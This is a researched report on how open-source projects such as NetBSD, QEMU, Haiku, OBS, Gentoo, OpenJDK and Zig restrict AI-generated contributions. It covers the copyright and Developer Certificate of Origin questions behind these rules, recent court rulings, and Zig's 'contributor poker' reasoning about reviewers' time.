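NetBSD is a free operating system that runs on many kinds of hardware. Its rule on LLMs is in the commit guidelines, which tell developers what they may add to the code. In NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), a developer reported on 15 May 2024 having just added the paragraph. The title refers to "the current policy", so the rule may be slightly older than the website paragraph.

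Under the new paragraph, code from an LLM "or similar technology" is "presumed to be tainted code". Developers must not commit it "without prior written approval by core", the small group that leads the project.

"Tainted" here means that the code may have a licence that doesn't let NetBSD distribute it. The guidelines already told developers who commit someone else's code to check its licence and ask the author whether they wrote all of it themselves. Developers can't get a reliable answer to these questions from an LLM. Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) explains that the models are trained on millions of lines of other people's code, and some of it could end up in NetBSD under an incompatible or proprietary licence.

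Because of the presumption, nobody has to prove that a particular piece of LLM code was copied. A developer who wants to use the code has to convince core to approve it, but the paragraph sets no criteria for approval. The paragraph mentions only code, not documentation, bug reports or comments, and specifies no penalty. The rule also covers patches from outsiders, because a NetBSD developer has to commit them.

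Veloren's version of NetBSD's rule, which Open Source Says No quotes, is stricter because it covers all "content" and has no exception for approval by a core team.

### QEMU

QEMU lets software written for one kind of computer run on another, and is also widely used to run virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share one physical machine. In May 2024, Daniel Berrangé proposed in *docs* that QEMU ban AI-generated code, and wrote that the patch "kicks the hornet's nest". The proposal then stalled. A revised version in *docs* the next year credits another developer, Markus Armbruster, with widening the wording from "AI code generators" to AI-generated "content", which includes documentation.

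QEMU introduced the ban in a change to its *docs* dated 16 June 2025 (Berrangé, 2025). The project didn't intend the ban to be permanent. The explanation in *docs* predicts that the tools will mature and that the legal questions will eventually be resolved. Until then, "It's best to start strict and safe, then relax."

Under QEMU's *Code provenance*, the project refuses a contribution if its maintainers believe that it includes AI output or may "derive from" such output. They don't need proof, because suspecting that a contributor used AI to generate part of a patch is enough. Rewriting the output by hand may not help, since the result could still "derive from" it. *Code provenance* mentions rejecting the contribution but not banning the contributor.

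QEMU's developers based the ban on the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement about a contributor's right to submit a change. Everyone who sends a patch to QEMU must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, which means they accept the DCO. They certify one of three things:

- they created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
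- it is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable open-source licence;
- somebody else who certified one of these things gave it to them, and they haven't changed it.

According to the policy, it is unclear how anybody could certify the second or third of these for AI output, because its copyright and licence status isn't settled. (Whether this worry is justified is a question for the next section.)

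QEMU's ban still lets contributors use AI to research algorithms, analyse code or debug, provided that none of the output goes into the contribution. For example, a contributor could ask a model why QEMU crashes and then write the fix herself, but she couldn't paste in the model's fix. The ban doesn't cover tools that follow fixed rules, such as spell checkers and search-and-replace programs.

QEMU also allows AI-written bug reports. In *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, Bennée (2026) asks reporters to be open about using LLMs, to cut speculation and wordy passages, and to rewrite elaborate tests in QEMU's own testing framework. AI-written reports have caused trouble. One account filed 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes, and another report ran to nearly 4,000 words about a fault that may or may not matter. But the reports often come with a test that reproduces the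 bug, and the developers are themselves experimenting with LLMs to sort incoming reports.

### Did QEMU's developers relax the ban?

In September 2025, Paolo Bonzini, a QEMU developer at the software company Red Hat, tried with little success to make it easier to get exceptions to QEMU's restrictions on AI-generated code. In a proposed change to QEMU's *docs/code-provenance*, he complained that the process for granting exceptions was "impossible to use". He wanted contributors to be able to request one for simple jobs with little or no creative content, such as updating every call to a certain function. He thought such changes were very unlikely to contain copied code and were easy to test and review.

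In *docs/code-provenance*, Bonzini also proposed adding an exception for mechanical changes to the policy, but the later text doesn't include it. The developers did accept a clearer procedure that Bonzini set out there. A contributor explains on the project's mailing list how they want to use AI and why they can still honestly accept the DCO, and the project decides whether the argument is convincing. Any exceptions are supposed to be listed below that procedure, but none are. In the same source, Bonzini also clarified that the policy covers generated content, not every use of the tools.

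A more ambitious proposal followed on 29 May 2026. In *docs/devel*, Bonzini (2026) suggested allowing AI for mechanical changes, bug fixes of up to 20 lines, tests, and documentation or code comments. Contributors would add an "AI-used-for:" line to the description of the change. Any other use of AI would need a maintainer's agreement in advance.

Bonzini argued that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not yet run into serious legal trouble, and that companies such as Red Hat considered the risk acceptable. But he acknowledged that volunteers don't have a company's legal backing. The four categories were therefore meant to contain work that QEMU could easily remove if somebody later found copied code in it. The limits would also keep reviewing manageable.

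Peter Maydell, another developer, agreed with most of this but saw a problem with combining the two reasons. A maintainer who doesn't mind the extra work can reasonably make an exception if the ban is meant to spare maintainers work, but if it is meant to limit how much code QEMU might have to remove, one maintainer's exception creates a risk for the whole project. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could sometimes judge that code was so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was practically impossible. That might work for a few lines connecting two parts of QEMU, but the maintainer would have to guess correctly about code they have never seen elsewhere. Maydell's objection seems stronger to the extent that the ban is about copyright.

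Maydell was most unhappy about AI-written documentation. Code has to compile and pass tests, he said, but only human readers can catch mistakes in documentation. Documentation should also record what the developers intended the program to do, which an LLM can't reliably work out from the code. Tsirkin considered AI very helpful for people who aren't native English speakers. Maydell didn't object to using AI for translation or grammar checks, only to having it draft the text from scratch. Bonzini largely shared his doubts.

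Despite these objections, several developers, including Alex Bennée, supported the proposal. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* correctly reported the change as a possibility. In June, devtake reported that QEMU already accepted AI code in low-risk parts of the program, but that seems to have been premature, since Open Source Says No still found the original ban in QEMU's policy on 12 October.

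Developers' attitudes may have changed faster than the written rule, though. In September, Bennée suggested that people who had automated their search for bugs "might as well go a step further and propose a patch". He added that if the patch became a massive redesign, the LLM might have misunderstood how QEMU works. He evidently expected some of these patches to come from LLMs, but he didn't explain how QEMU could accept them under its policy.

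### Haiku

Haiku, an open-source operating system, has a less clear rule than the other three projects. In a forum discussion, *What are the AI usage guidelines for core OS contributions?*, one participant understood the rule as a ban on writing code directly with an LLM, and argued that also banning the use of AI-generated documentation would be unenforceable because people might read some without knowing it. Another participant replied that this was "just your opinion" and that the official rules were on the project's Policies page, not in its AGENTS.md file. The reply also mentioned contributions that the project "cannot accept", so Haiku evidently refuses something, but the participants disagreed about how much.

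An earlier post in *Native apps* described LLM use as "not currently banned". Contributors still had to know who owned the copyright in their code and whether its licence let Haiku use it. If they couldn't identify the owner for certain, they shouldn't submit the code. The poster gave a practical reason similar to Bonzini's. By the time somebody notices a copyright problem, other people may have changed the same file, and the developers have to separate those changes from the code that needs rewriting.

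A post in *Shhh... Haiku isn't blind anymore!* takes a similarly relaxed view. The poster says the policy requires contributors to avoid copyright violations but doesn't ban AI outright. The poster suggests that contributors could read AI-generated code and write something based on it, much as Haiku's developers consult Linux drivers without copying them. They could also search the web for pieces of the generated code to check that it wasn't copied. QEMU's rule would probably prohibit the first approach and certainly the second.

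A participant in *Will AI ever be used in Haiku?* sounded stricter, comparing LLM-generated code to code with an incompatible licence, "which is also not allowed". The participant admitted that people could probably sneak in either kind, but said a prohibition still deters some of them.

Suppose someone generates a driver with an LLM, searches for its most distinctive lines and finds no match. Haiku's developers could review it under the relaxed reading of the rule, but should reject it under the strict one, however original it looks. A web search can't rule out copying from code that isn't online or that the model has slightly altered, so even the requirement to trace copyright for certain would exclude a lot of LLM code. The posts show people interpreting the rule, not adopting it, and don't make its date clear. The poster who wrote "not currently banned" may have done so before Haiku's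 developers tightened the rule, or may have read it more generously than others did.

Haiku's restrictions led some developers to start a fork, RenkuOS. They say they "hit walls" when they tried to use AI tools in their work on Haiku, and they explicitly allow AI-assisted code in RenkuOS. They left the project, so their account is better evidence that Haiku discouraged them than of exactly what its policy forbids.

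### OBS

OBS, the video recording and streaming program, adopted its AI policy before NetBSD or QEMU did. The policy is mostly about wasted reviewing time. The maintainers warn that contributors who don't understand OBS probably can't fix an AI's mistakes, so invalid submissions take reviewers' time away from legitimate ones. They then add that AI systems can reproduce code whose licence would keep it out of OBS.

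According to a 2024 copy of its contribution guide, OBS does not allow submissions "created largely or entirely by AI systems" and "heavily" discourages the use of GitHub Copilot and other assistive tools. OBS may ban people who send low-effort or incorrect submissions made with AI from contributing to the part of the project they submitted to, or to the whole project.

So the policy doesn't exclude all AI code. The maintainers dislike it when a contributor writes most of a patch and lets Copilot complete a few lines, but they don't prohibit it. The policy sets no threshold for "largely", so presumably whoever reviews the patch decides. A contributor can also risk a ban for a bad patch made with an otherwise permitted tool, while a careful, correct patch written entirely by AI breaks the first rule but doesn't meet the conditions for a ban.

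OBS has a separate rule for add-ons and other resources people share on its forum. OBS Project's *Forum Resource and IP Policy* heavily discourages those made even partly with LLMs, and moderators may refuse them. In *AI Policy and Resource Considerations*, streamn-dad reported that moderators had removed two resources for lacking the disclaimer required by the forum's AI rules, and agreed that this was "completely warranted".

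### How accurate is the Lunduke list?

| | NetBSD | QEMU | Haiku | OBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | By 15 May 2024 | 16 June 2025 | Unclear | February 2023 |
| Prohibited | LLM-generated code | Patches, including documentation, with AI-generated content | Code of uncertain copyright, perhaps all LLM code | Submissions largely or entirely made by AI |
| Exception or permitted use | Prior written approval | Research, debugging and bug reports | Disputed | Assistive tools, but discouraged |
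| Who decides | Core group | Maintainers, with exceptions discussed on the mailing list | Developers who review the code | Presumably the maintainers |
| Stated penalty for contributors | None | Rejection of the patch | Unclear | Possible ban |

QEMU bans LLM-generated patches but not LLM-generated bug reports. NetBSD bans LLM-generated code by default, although core can approve exceptions. OBS restricts LLM contributions but does not ban them all. All three projects would normally refuse a six-line fix written entirely by an LLM. If the contributor writes five of the lines and Copilot completes the sixth, QEMU's rule still excludes the patch and NetBSD's still requires approval for the generated line, but OBS's maintainers could merge it.

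Haiku is the least certain entry on the list. Its developers clearly accept LLM code less freely than code a contributor wrote unaided, but people on its forum were still arguing about whether the project bans it.

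## Does AI-generated code put a project's copyright at risk?

QEMU and NetBSD refuse most LLM-written code mainly because it may belong to somebody else. Models sometimes reproduce code from their training data, though the risk is probably small for an ordinary patch. None of the leading court rulings up to December 2026 concerns a project that merged such code, so it is hard to predict how a court would treat one.

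Yang and colleagues list provenance, meaning where code came from and under what licence, among seven recurring concerns in their 67 projects. People arguing about provenance often conflate three questions: whether a model copied somebody's code, whether anybody owns code that it didn't copy, and whether the AI company was allowed to train on other people's code.

### What a contributor certifies

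Suppose an operating system's network driver loses its connection whenever a laptop wakes from sleep. A contributor asks a model for a fix and gets 40 lines of code. She renames two variables, rewrites an error message and checks that her laptop now reconnects. She doesn't know that 35 of the lines closely follow a Linux driver.

Her project uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone build the code into a product and keep that product's source secret. The Linux driver has a stricter licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who distributes a program built on GPL code must offer the whole program's source on the same terms. The project can't obey the GPL and also let its own users keep their products' source secret.

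Before the project will look at the fix, she has to accept the DCO. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* explains that there is exactly one DCO text, so she has the same three options as a contributor to QEMU. None of them fits her patch well:

- Under clause (a), she would certify that she created at least part of the code, which is true, and that she has the right to submit it. That depends on where the model got the rest, which she can't tell.
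- Clause (b) covers earlier work that, to the best of her knowledge, has a suitable licence. She doesn't know of any, so she has no licence to check.
- Clause (c) relies on another person's certification, and a model isn't a person and hasn't certified anything.

Under a fourth clause, she agrees that the project will keep a public record of her contribution and sign-off.

She would probably sign under clause (a) in good faith, and she would be wrong. QEMU's developers think nobody in her position should sign, because a contributor must "fully understand" the copyright and licence status of a patch, and the status of AI output is "ill-defined". This standard is stricter than clause (b), which allows for honest ignorance, but it is a fair reading of clause (a), where the contributor states outright that she has the right to submit the code.

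The AI company's terms don't solve her problem either. A QEMU draft (2023) questioned some vendors' claim that users can choose any licence for the output. A vendor can give up its own claim to the 40 lines, but not the Linux developer's. Berrangé, who drafted QEMU's ban, pointed out that when a model's training data is known, it often includes a lot of material under restrictive licences.

### What happens if the code has to come out

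Three years later, the Linux driver's author notices the resemblance. The contributor's good faith wouldn't necessarily protect the project, because even unintentional copying can infringe copyright in the United States. The author could sue, but might only ask the project to remove the code.

The author could instead send a takedown notice to the site that hosts the project. GitHub processes hundreds of these notices a month under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US copyright law. It hosts 518 million projects, so any one of them is unlikely to receive a notice, but GitHub warns of "ripple effects" when widely used code disappears.

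The 35 lines would be easy to delete, but by then other developers may have adapted the fix for four more network cards, and those versions may also derive from the Linux driver. Laptops would lose their connections again until somebody who hasn't studied that driver wrote a replacement. The old code would also remain in earlier releases and in the products of companies that relied on the MIT licence.

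Dealing with a copyright problem in one small fix might take a project a week of unpleasant work. It would take much longer if the project had merged thousands of AI-written patches without recording which they were, because a problem in one would give people a reason to suspect the rest.

The author of the Linux driver might also have no claim. Copyright covers the way someone expresses an idea, but US courts may refuse to protect the wording if there are only one or two sensible ways to express it, a doctrine called "merger". If the network card only wakes up when a program sends it five commands in a fixed order, any working fix will contain those five commands. Merger would be less likely to explain thirty-five lines with the same structure and the same odd choices.

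### Do models copy code?

The best-known lawsuit about AI-generated code began with a complaint of this kind. Anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot, a coding tool whose model was trained on public code on GitHub. They gave examples in which they said Copilot had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without their names, copyright notices or licence terms.

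On 16 September 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the programmers on the main point in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. They had relied on a section of the DMCA that forbids removing copyright management information from a work. Writing for the court, Miller (2026) held that Copilot creates a new work that never contained this information, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

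The judges didn't consider a separate theory about the material that went into the model because, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, the programmers hadn't given the court sufficient notice of it. The appeal didn't include two breach-of-contract claims, one alleging that the companies broke open-source licences and the other that GitHub sold licensed material.

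The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, called the ruling "a big win" for internet users and programmers (Mullin, 2026, *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*). But the ruling would do little to help the operating system in the example. The Linux developer's main complaint would be that the project had copied his code, and the Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether near-verbatim output infringes copyright. Even CCIA, a technology industry association that supported the defendants, acknowledges in *Doe v. Github* (2026) that AI-generated code "can still lead to copyright or DMCA liability".

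For most projects, how often models copy code matters more than whether they can. Red Hat's *AI-assisted development and open source* argues that copying is rare. According to the company, the early copying claims against Copilot that held up typically involved people deliberately trying to make it reproduce known code. Red Hat says it has since seen no credible evidence that widely used tools systematically reproduce enough code to raise copyright concerns.

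Red Hat doesn't give a rate, though, and copying is easy to miss. The contributor with the network driver had no reason to search for a Linux original, and neither did the maintainer who merged her working fix. Even if a model copied a substantial passage in only one patch out of a thousand (an invented figure), a project that merged 5,000 AI-written patches a year would take in about five copied passages a year without knowing which they were.

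### Who owns code that a model wrote?

If the model's 40 lines don't resemble anyone's code, the project doesn't have to worry about a claim from another copyright owner, but the lines may have no owner at all.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect AI output only where a human author "has determined sufficient expressive elements". IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that, with current technology, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control".

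The Office illustrated this with an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report*, the model followed the prompt but also determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand nobody had requested. The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes the user an author. A request to "fix the connection after sleep" leaves at least as much to the model. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington likewise held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author.

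People who use AI as an assistant don't lose the copyright in their own work, as Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability* explains. A contributor who designs a fix, writes most of it and lets a model complete a few lines can still hold copyright in her part.

A project can lawfully use code that nobody owns, but it can't enforce its licence on that code. This hardly matters under the MIT licence, which permits almost everything. It matters more under the GPL, because a company could put the AI-written parts in a closed product and ignore the GPL. A few such lines scattered through a large program would be of little use to the company, but if a model wrote nearly the whole program, the GPL might protect very little of it.

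Red Hat suggests giving an entirely AI-generated repository an extremely permissive licence, such as the Unlicense, and reconsidering the licence as people add their own work. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are documenting what their engineers contribute and relying more on trade secrets. An open-source project can keep such records too, but it can't rely on trade secrets because its code is public.

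### Was the training lawful?

Courts in the United States and Europe have not settled this question. American cases mostly depend on fair use, the rule that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool with material derived from headnotes in the legal database Westlaw. Headnotes are short summaries of the points in a court decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

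Ross's tool searched for legal material and did not write anything. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect parties in generative AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately.

The court also held that copyright protects the headnotes, but the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. If courts become more willing to protect short, factual text, they may also become more willing to protect short, functional code, which would strengthen the Linux developer's claim to his 35 lines.

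A federal judge in California held that Meta's training of its AI on books was fair use. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the 13 authors who had sued asked him for permission to appeal, pointing out that judges had already reached different conclusions on the question. In a draft report of May 2025, the Copyright Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not.

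In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the first generative AI case before the European Union's top court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company accuses Google of using its news articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. An Advocate General, whose advice doesn't bind the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026; summarised in Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He thinks the court should decline to answer the questions about training, partly because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

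Szpunar discussed training anyway and concluded that it involves copying protected works. But he read the EU's exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) broadly enough to help AI companies. dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) summarises his view as mostly permitting AI training. Rights holders can opt out of the exception, so some training could still be unlawful. Szpunar also thought Google may be liable for some of Gemini's answers, but that part of his opinion concerns a special right of press publishers and doesn't apply to code.

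These cases matter less to the operating system with the network driver than the headlines suggest. If training was unlawful, the obvious defendant is the company that trained the model. A ruling that training was lawful wouldn't change how closely the contributor's 35 lines follow the Linux driver.

### The case for signing anyway

Red Hat responds to QEMU's argument by saying that contributors can certify AI-assisted code much as they certify any other code. According to the company, nobody has ever read the DCO as requiring every line to be the contributor's own creative work. Developers have always signed off on patches full of routine code that has no copyright. Red Hat argues that the DCO exists to make contributors take responsibility for a patch by confirming that they have made reasonable checks and believe they have the right to submit it.

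This handles the ownership problem well. Under clause (a), a contributor certifies that she has the right to submit the code. She can have that right without owning all of the code, and she may submit lines that nobody owns.

Someone who copies a Linux driver by hand usually knows it, so a contributor's signature is some evidence that she didn't copy her code. The signature is weaker evidence if she used a model, because she can sign honestly without knowing whether the output was copied. Red Hat recommends reviewing AI output carefully, disclosing substantial use of AI, and turning on any feature that flags long matches with existing open-source code. A good matching tool would probably have caught the network driver copied from Linux, because the original is public, but it couldn't catch copies of code missing from its database.

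Red Hat also points out that cautious companies worried for years that contributors might slip "laundered" code into open-source projects under false terms, and that these fears proved unfounded. A post in Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a Node.js contributor, repeats and endorses this argument. That history is reasonable evidence that copyright owners rarely come forward, but the earlier contributors mostly knew where their code came from.

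Red Hat acknowledges its commercial interest in AI's success. Its staff don't all agree. Berrangé sent his proposal for QEMU's ban from a Red Hat address. Bonzini, also of Red Hat, wrote that exceptions to the ban would not "solve the AI copyright problem". They would mean only that a reasonable contributor could take a certain position and that QEMU was comfortable with it.

The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, takes a position similar to Red Hat's. The draft in its *AI policy template* lets contributors use AI if the result meets the foundation's intellectual property rules, so contributors still have to check that it does.

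AI companies have offered to take on some of the legal risk. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products, and to pay any judgment or settlement, as long as they used the built-in filters. OpenAI made a similar offer that November for ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform.

Such an offer may help a contributor whose employer pays for the tool. It did not cover people using the free version of ChatGPT, and a project that merges a customer's patch isn't the customer. Even with the money, volunteers would still have to rewrite the network driver.

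### Why Gentoo's ban doesn't depend on copyright alone

Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-assisted contributions on 14 April 2024. heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code* reports that Gentoo's seven-member council made the decision, and Michał Górny, who had proposed the ban, announced that the vote was unanimous. Contributors may not submit any content created "with the assistance of" AI tools that process natural language. The ban is broader than QEMU's rule because Górny's proposal also covered bug reports, which QEMU lets people write with AI.

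Górny's original proposal to Gentoo gave three reasons for a ban, including copyright and quality. The copyright argument, which resembles QEMU's, was that there was "a good risk" the tools would produce material Gentoo couldn't legally use. On quality, Górny accepted that an LLM could help a careful person but didn't trust every contributor to know the risks.

His ethical objections were to the AI companies themselves. In a later explanation, described in Harper's *Linux distros ban 'tainted' AI-generated code*, the project accuses the companies of "blatant copyright violation" in training their models. It also objects to the natural resources they consume and to the help LLMs give scammers.

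Robin Johnson, another Gentoo developer, questioned the quality argument even then. He thought the best models could probably write ebuilds (the scripts that tell Gentoo how to build and install a program) with fewer rule violations than most contributors. He worried more about people submitting poor output without realising it was poor. But he agreed with the legal objection and wanted Gentoo's copyright policy to state that contributors could not yet use the DCO for AI-generated work.

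The council can reconsider the ban if somebody presents a tool without copyright, ethical or quality problems. A court ruling that AI companies' training is lawful would not be enough, because people may still believe that the companies mistreat programmers. QEMU's developers, by contrast, expect to relax their ban as the legal questions are resolved.

The ban can't keep all AI-written code out of Gentoo, though. The proposal covered only Gentoo's own material and acknowledged that the project could do little about the programs it packages. For example, Gentoo's users may still install a text editor whose developers used an LLM.

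### Do OpenJDK's reasons add up?

OpenJDK is the open-source project behind Java, a programming language that many large organisations rely on. Its main backer is the software company Oracle. OpenJDK's governing board was discussing AI contributions by November 2024, when its minutes recorded the "potential legal implications" (OpenJDK, 2024). The project published an interim ban on these contributions in early April 2026.

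OpenJDK contributors may use generative AI to research, debug and review the project's code, but they may not submit AI-generated content, even in an email. InfoQ's *Oracle's OpenJDK Bans Generative AI Contributions While Oracle's GraalVM Allows Them* (2026) reports that rewriting ten of 100 AI-generated lines doesn't make the code acceptable, because the rest still came from a model.

The policy's legal reason is that ownership of AI output is "the subject of active litigation". Every contributor must sign the Oracle Contributor Agreement, which grants Oracle rights in their code, so they must own those rights. The policy's other two reasons are that plausible but incorrect code wastes reviewers' time and that critical systems depend on Java.

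Ownership is a bigger problem for OpenJDK than for projects that use the DCO, because the agreement requires contributors to grant Oracle rights in their code, and they can't grant rights that don't exist. Under the DCO, a contributor needs only the right to submit the code, which she can have even if nobody owns it. For code that a model wrote from a prompt, the Copyright Office's position is worse for OpenJDK than the uncertainty the project describes. But the ban also covers patches that a contributor mostly wrote herself, and she may well own most of those. The Copilot, Ross and Like Company cases aren't about who owns a model's output, so they won't settle the question.

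The legal reason looks less decisive because Oracle's GraalVM project allows AI-assisted code under the same contributor agreement. GraalVM, which runs programs written in Java and other languages, published its policy in mid-April 2026. Contributors must understand, check and defend everything they submit, and reviewers may ask where the code came from.

Sai Rahul Poruri, who runs the open-source organisation FOSS United, told Open Source For You that he thinks OpenJDK's real motive is concern about intellectual property, not reviewing time, safety or security. The comparison with GraalVM doesn't disprove this, since OpenJDK has a separate governing board that may be more cautious about the same legal risk. But the other reasons are also plausible, because a mistake in OpenJDK could affect a huge number of systems and many other projects have complained about the reviewing burden.

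OpenJDK now requires each author to tick a box confirming that the contribution complies with its AI policy. A pull request can't proceed until the box is ticked, as Kevin, a developer on the project, explained to people with open pull requests. This would have been easier for the contributor with the network driver to answer truthfully than the DCO was, because she knew that she had used a model but couldn't have known whether her code came from Linux.

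## Why does Zig refuse AI contributions even when the code works?

Zig's reviewers can't help every newcomer, so they choose people they expect to stay, and a working patch from an LLM doesn't persuade them that the contributor will. Zig's developers don't base their ban on copyright, which Cro's article never mentions. On Ziggit, a forum for Zig programmers, Cro wrote that the team hadn't discussed the other controversies over AI in detail because it already had "a much more pressing reason" to refuse.

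### What the rule covers

In April 2026 the rule covered only issues, pull requests and comments. By July, Zig's *Code of Conduct* had a longer list. Contributors must not use an LLM to:

- write code or prose, including text that they then paraphrase;
- edit their own text, even to correct spelling or grammar;
- translate;
- brainstorm, if they then share the results, even in their own words;
- find bugs.

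Contributors to Zig may not use chatbots or LLM services, or talk about using them. Someone who writes "I used Claude for this" in a pull request has therefore broken both rules.

People who don't write English can post in their own language, and readers translate the post with whatever tool they like. This is less convenient for readers, but they can check the translation against the original.

The rule applies only to Zig's IRC channel, its development chat and its section of the code-hosting site Codeberg. It doesn't cover programs written in Zig or communities that others run, such as the Ziggit forum. *Ziggit and Large Language Models*, a post there, says the forum has room for discussions of agentic coding, in which an AI agent does much of the programming.

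Cro and Andrew Kelley, Zig's creator, enforce the rule. Anyone who suspects a violation has to tell them privately, because the code of conduct also forbids public accusations. Cro wrote on Ziggit that if the maintainers suspect somebody is using an LLM to generate code or to argue about it, they close the pull request and ban the person from the repository.

### Contributor poker

Zig's maintainers help newcomers improve imperfect patches in the hope that those newcomers will stay. Cro argues that most of a contributor's value comes later, when that person knows the code and needs little supervision, and that the maintainers would stop accepting imperfect patches if they cared only about the code in front of them.

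Cro calls this "contributor poker", after the card players' saying "you play the person, not the cards", where the cards are a contributor's first patch. He gives two examples of newcomers who proved worth helping. Ryan Liptak enabled Zig to compile Windows resource files, which are used to give a program its icon, among other things. Frank Denis worked on the cryptography in Zig's standard library, and Cro says he wouldn't know how to put a price on that work. He doesn't say how many other newcomers received similar help and then left.

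In Zig's early days, the team could take a chance on every contributor, but it no longer can. Kelley said in an interview with JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, that more than 200 pull requests were waiting for review. According to the transcript, *Zig 2026* (2026), the Zig Software Foundation employs only Kelley and pays about five full-time contractors.

Most of the LLM-based contributions this small team received were bad. Besides the people who pasted in an LLM's replies to reviewers, some sent patches that were full of invented details and didn't compile, and some sent 10,000 lines as their first pull request. Kelley called such contributions "invariably garbage" and said they had negative value, because they take up review time and leave the project with nothing.

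Cro calls all this a misuse of the tool and says the team doesn't think misuse is all AI is good for. He accepts that an LLM user could "in theory be a valid contributor", but he considers it irrational to bet on LLM users while Zig has "a huge pool of other contributors" without that risk.

Willison reads the argument more strictly. In his view LLM assistance "breaks that completely", because even if the model produces a perfect pull request, the time spent reviewing it doesn't help Zig gain a confident, trustworthy contributor. That is true of somebody who only passes messages between the reviewer and the model, but less obviously true of somebody who uses a model to learn how the compiler works. Cro's version is easier to defend because it requires only that people who use LLMs be less likely to become trustworthy contributors.

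### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that helping a newcomer takes the team 10 hours, and that each newcomer who stays eventually saves the team 100 hours. The team breaks even if one newcomer in ten stays. Suppose also that 15% of newcomers who don't use LLMs stay, compared with 12% of careful LLM users and 3% of careless ones.

| Group | Chance of staying | Expected gain per newcomer | Expected gain from 100 hours of help |
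|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM | 15% | 5 hours | 50 hours |
| Careful LLM users | 12% | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Careless LLM users | 3% | −7 hours | −70 hours |

Helping someone in the first group takes 10 hours and has a 15% chance of saving 100, for an expected gain of 5 hours. With unlimited time, the team should also help the careful LLM users, since it gains 2 hours on each.

But the team has only 100 hours, enough to help ten people. Helping a careful LLM user instead of someone from the first group leaves the team 3 hours worse off on average. So Zig's maintainers can believe that careful LLM users are worth helping and still have a good reason to turn them away.

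The same can happen even if careful LLM users are as likely to stay as anyone else. If the maintainers need two extra hours to tell a careful user from a careless one, the expected gain falls from 5 hours to 3. Cro says on Ziggit that the team doesn't have "the luxury" of finding out which LLM users are good while more promising bets pile up.

Different numbers can reverse the result. If only six newcomers from the first group turn up, the team has 40 hours left, and it gives up 8 hours of expected gain by refusing four careful LLM users. If LLMs help people learn the code, so that 20% of careful LLM users stay, the team is choosing the wrong group.

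### Does using an LLM predict who stays?

Cro says LLM use "at the very least correlates" with a lower chance of becoming trusted. He has seen a lot of pull requests, but he gives no figures, and his experience probably exaggerates the correlation because maintainers are most likely to notice LLM use when the output is bad. If a careful user's patch looks normal, they will probably remember its author as someone who didn't use an LLM. Another participant in the discussion similarly suggested that some very good contributions might involve LLMs.

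Cro also thinks LLMs make people worse contributors. He calls them "inherently tools for offloading the work of thinking a problem through", which would leave their users with less understanding of the code. A critic on the forum compared this to saying that anyone who uses Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, must be copying and pasting from it. Some people do copy code from the site without understanding it, but others learn from the answers, so the critic seems right that the harm isn't inherent. Cro's argument only requires the harm to be common, though.

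The maintainer of beam, a Haskell database library, has had a better experience. *Interesting LLM policy for the Zig language* includes the maintainer's account of an influx of outside contributions, some made with LLMs, to code that is "famously opaque" to outsiders. The maintainer thinks LLMs gave people the confidence to try, and found the contributions high-quality from the start. Stenberg said something similar about curl's newcomers in December. Neither reported whether the LLM users stayed longer than other contributors. Beam is also a specialised library, so it probably attracts fewer people who just want a well-known project on their profile.

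Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, is a counterexample from Zig's own community. Ghostty is written in Zig, and Kelley, Zig's creator, praised its code quality in the JetBrains interview. Yet Hashimoto (2026), in *Pledging Another $400,000 to the Zig Software Foundation*, writes, "I use AI heavily." So heavy AI use is compatible with the kind of work Kelley admires. But Kelley already knows Hashimoto's work, and a reviewer has much less information when judging a stranger's patch.

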